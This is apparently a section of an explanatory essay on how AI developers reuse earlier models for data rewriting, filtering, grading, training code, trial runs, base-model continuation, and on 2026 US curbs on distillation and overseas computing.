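An earlier model can rewrite training data for a later one. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes using a language model to rephrase documents, since repeated training on the same text brings diminishing returns. In a test on encyclopaedia text, a model trained ten times on the original answered 23.8 per cent of factual questions correctly, while a model trained once on each of ten rephrasings answered 28.9 per cent correctly.

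Developers also use models to select training data. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta used its previous model, Llama 2, to judge whether web pages met a written standard of quality. It then trained a small, fast network on those judgements and used it to score the rest. Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and other qualities when preparing the data for Qwen3.

Developers also use earlier models to grade answers. When a program could not check an answer, DeepSeek showed it to DeepSeek-V3 with the correct one and asked whether they matched, so V3 helped choose the examples that trained R1. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes how the Indian company Gnani.AI trained a grader for open-ended answers. The grader had 26 billion parameters and was more accurate on a standard test of graders than a model nine times its size. But the model trained against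 its judgements lost some of its other abilities, and Gnani had to restore them by distillation.

Finally, models write code for training their successors. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write and improve programs, had sped up one of the calculations in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said its team had used early versions of the model to debug the model's own training.

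A developer could replace most of this help with human labour. People can grade answers and write code, and earlier laboratories filtered web pages with simple word statistics. A company that refused all help from earlier models would have higher costs and probably worse data, but these reports contain no evidence that it would fail. It would have trouble proving that its training data contained no model output, since the web is now full of text that models wrote.

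### Small runs before large ones

Laboratories also build small models just before a large one, as the Olmo 3 team did. Small models are cheap enough to train that a laboratory can try many designs, data mixtures and settings, and the results help predict how the large model will turn out.

The best-known prediction is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models. The curve had the same form as the one Gundlach and colleagues used to compare transformers with LSTMs. It predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately, although none of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A hundred runs of that size would together have used at most 1 per cent as much compute as GPT-4. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but warned that some abilities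 remained hard to predict.

More recent laboratories work much the same way. Before training Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, Moonshot tried its chosen optimizer on a model with 53 billion. Some attention logits grew past 1,000, which can make training unstable. Moonshot added a step that shrinks the responsible weights when this happens, then trained the full model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. Without the trial, it might have found the problem weeks into a run that cost millions of dollars.

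Small trial runs don't reveal every problem. OpenAI did several for GPT-4.5, its largest model when it came out in February 2025. According to the team, a rare bug in a standard summing function still caused a confusing variety of faults during the main run. The finished model was also a commercial disappointment, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API less than five months after launch. It scored 36.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 87.3 per cent for the much cheaper o3-mini, which had been trained to reason at length. Meta had a similar experience with Llama 4 Behemoth. It announced the model in April 2025, while still training it, and then postponed the release, reportedly because engineers doubted that it was enough of an improvement. Meta had already used Behemoth as a teacher for a smaller model that it did release, though.

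Whether to skip the small runs is a question of risk and cost. Let M be the cost of a full-sized run, p the chance that it fails without small runs, q the chance that it fails with them, and s what the small runs cost. If the laboratory keeps trying until a run succeeds, and learns nothing from its failures, the expected costs are

$$\frac{M}{1-p} \quad \text{without small runs, and} \quad s + \frac{M}{1-q} \quad \text{with them.}$$

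Suppose, with invented figures, that a large run costs $100 million (M) and that its chance of failure is 50 per cent without small runs first (p) and 10 per cent with them (q). The expected cost of a success is $200 million without small runs and $111 million plus the cost of the small runs (s) with them, so small runs are worth doing if they cost less than $89 million. A laboratory with enough money could skip them and still succeed, perhaps at the first attempt. In practice, it would learn from each failed large model what it could have learned from small ones.

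The published cost of a model can leave out the earlier work behind it. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million processor-hours to train, or about $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its report that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, but many readers took it for the cost of developing the model.

### Continuing someone else's model

National AI projects often build on much more of other developers' work than xAI or DeepSeek did. Gnani's model for English and eight Indian languages, released in October 2026, starts from the base model of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Gnani kept all 52 layers and nearly all of the 31.75 billion parameters, added its own vocabulary, and trained the model further with more pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Gnani calls the model "sovereign" and controls the finished weights, but Nvidia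 did the most expensive part of the training.

Inheriting a model also limits what a developer can change. Nemotron's tokenizer split words in Indian languages into many tokens, nearly five per word for Malayalam, and users pay for every token. Gnani could not simply replace the tokenizer, because the model had learned what each of the old tokens meant, so it added 32,000 new ones. It set each new token's initial embedding to the average of the embeddings of the old tokens that used to spell it. Across the eight languages, tokens per word fell by 38.6 per cent.

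The next step nearly ruined the model. Gnani wanted to train only the new tokens and leave the old ones alone, so it set the gradients of the old ones to zero. But its optimizer also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\hat{m}_t - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t$$

The middle term comes from the gradient, and the last term is the decay, which still applies when the middle term is zero. Each update reduces the values by only five millionths, but over 8,000 updates this adds up to 4 per cent. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four choices per question, fell from 79 to 34 per cent. Gnani caught the error during a short preliminary step and fixed it by restoring the old values after every update.

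The finished model scores 5.2 points higher than Nvidia's base model on a combination of Indian-language tests, and 1.7 points lower on English ones. On one test of finding answers in Indian-language texts, reinforcement learning had the side effect of raising the share of questions answered in English from 8.7 to 91.7 per cent, because none of the rewards depended on the language of the answer. A developer starting from an existing base model can skip most of the cost of pretraining, but still has to do its own testing.

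### Maturity stages in organisations

A firm that rents a frontier model benefits from every stage of its training, but consultants often warn that the firm must still go through stages of its own. *Strategic leapfrogging* (Hoque and Scade, 2026) describes five levels of "AI maturity", from scattered experiments to AI throughout the organisation. Companies normally start with predictive models, then adopt systems that generate text, and finally agents that act on their own. Hoque and Scade argue that established companies cannot skip whole levels, because their old software, habits and skills get in the way.

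They do allow leaps in limited areas. For example, a company with no experience of predictive models might give one department a language model for searching its documents. They expect leaps to work where the task has clear boundaries, managers are committed and there is little old software to connect to. They advise against leaping where a failure could kill someone, where regulators require gradual steps, or where old systems depend on one another in undocumented ways.

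The advice is sensible, but the evidence for the levels is thin. The consultants rely on their own experience and an unnamed study of 500 listed companies, which reportedly found that companies did better financially when they matched technology projects to their level of maturity. This may be because well-run companies tend both to choose suitable projects and to perform well financially. The finding also concerns technology projects in general, and a rented language model needs much less preparation than most of them.

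Hoque and Scade's main example of a successful leap is Lemonade, an American insurer that launched in 2016 with a bot for handling claims. It skipped both small pilots and the usual stage in which software assists human claims staff. They point out that Lemonade has more than 2,000 customers per employee, nearly four times as many as established insurers. But that ratio also depends on what a company sells, and Lemonade began with cheap policies for renters. The bot also settled only about a third of claims without human involvement, according to Lemonade's 2020 prospectus. And Lemonade was a new company, so the claim about established firms does not apply to it.

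Klarna, a Swedish payments company founded in 2005, is a better test. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, the work of 700 people. In 2025 its chief executive said that cutting costs had gone too far and harmed quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, though it kept the assistant. This doesn't show that Klarna needed to go through earlier maturity stages first, because it had misjudged how many customers wanted to talk to a person, and it would not have learned that from a year of building predictive models.

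### The restrictions of 2026

In late 2026, American companies and the US government began to cut off some of what Chinese developers get from American models and chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose terms restrict using their models' answers to train competitors, got better at detecting and blocking this practice, known as distillation. On 19 November, a new Commerce Department rule began to require licences for large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese companies had been renting. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes distillation and renting overseas computing as tactics on which the Chinese companies had long relied.

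The first reported effects are delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of these people said that safeguards against distillation contributed to the delay, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

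If these delays are typical, the inheritance saved developers time and money but was not necessary for progress. If Chinese models fell steadily further behind, that would support the claim that latecomers depend on current frontier models. A gap of more than 14 months would be larger than any Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. Even then, nobody could easily tell whether the cause was the loss of teacher models or the loss of chips, because both happened at about the same time. Chinese developers also still have the answers they have collected, the methods they have read about and the models they have trained. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.
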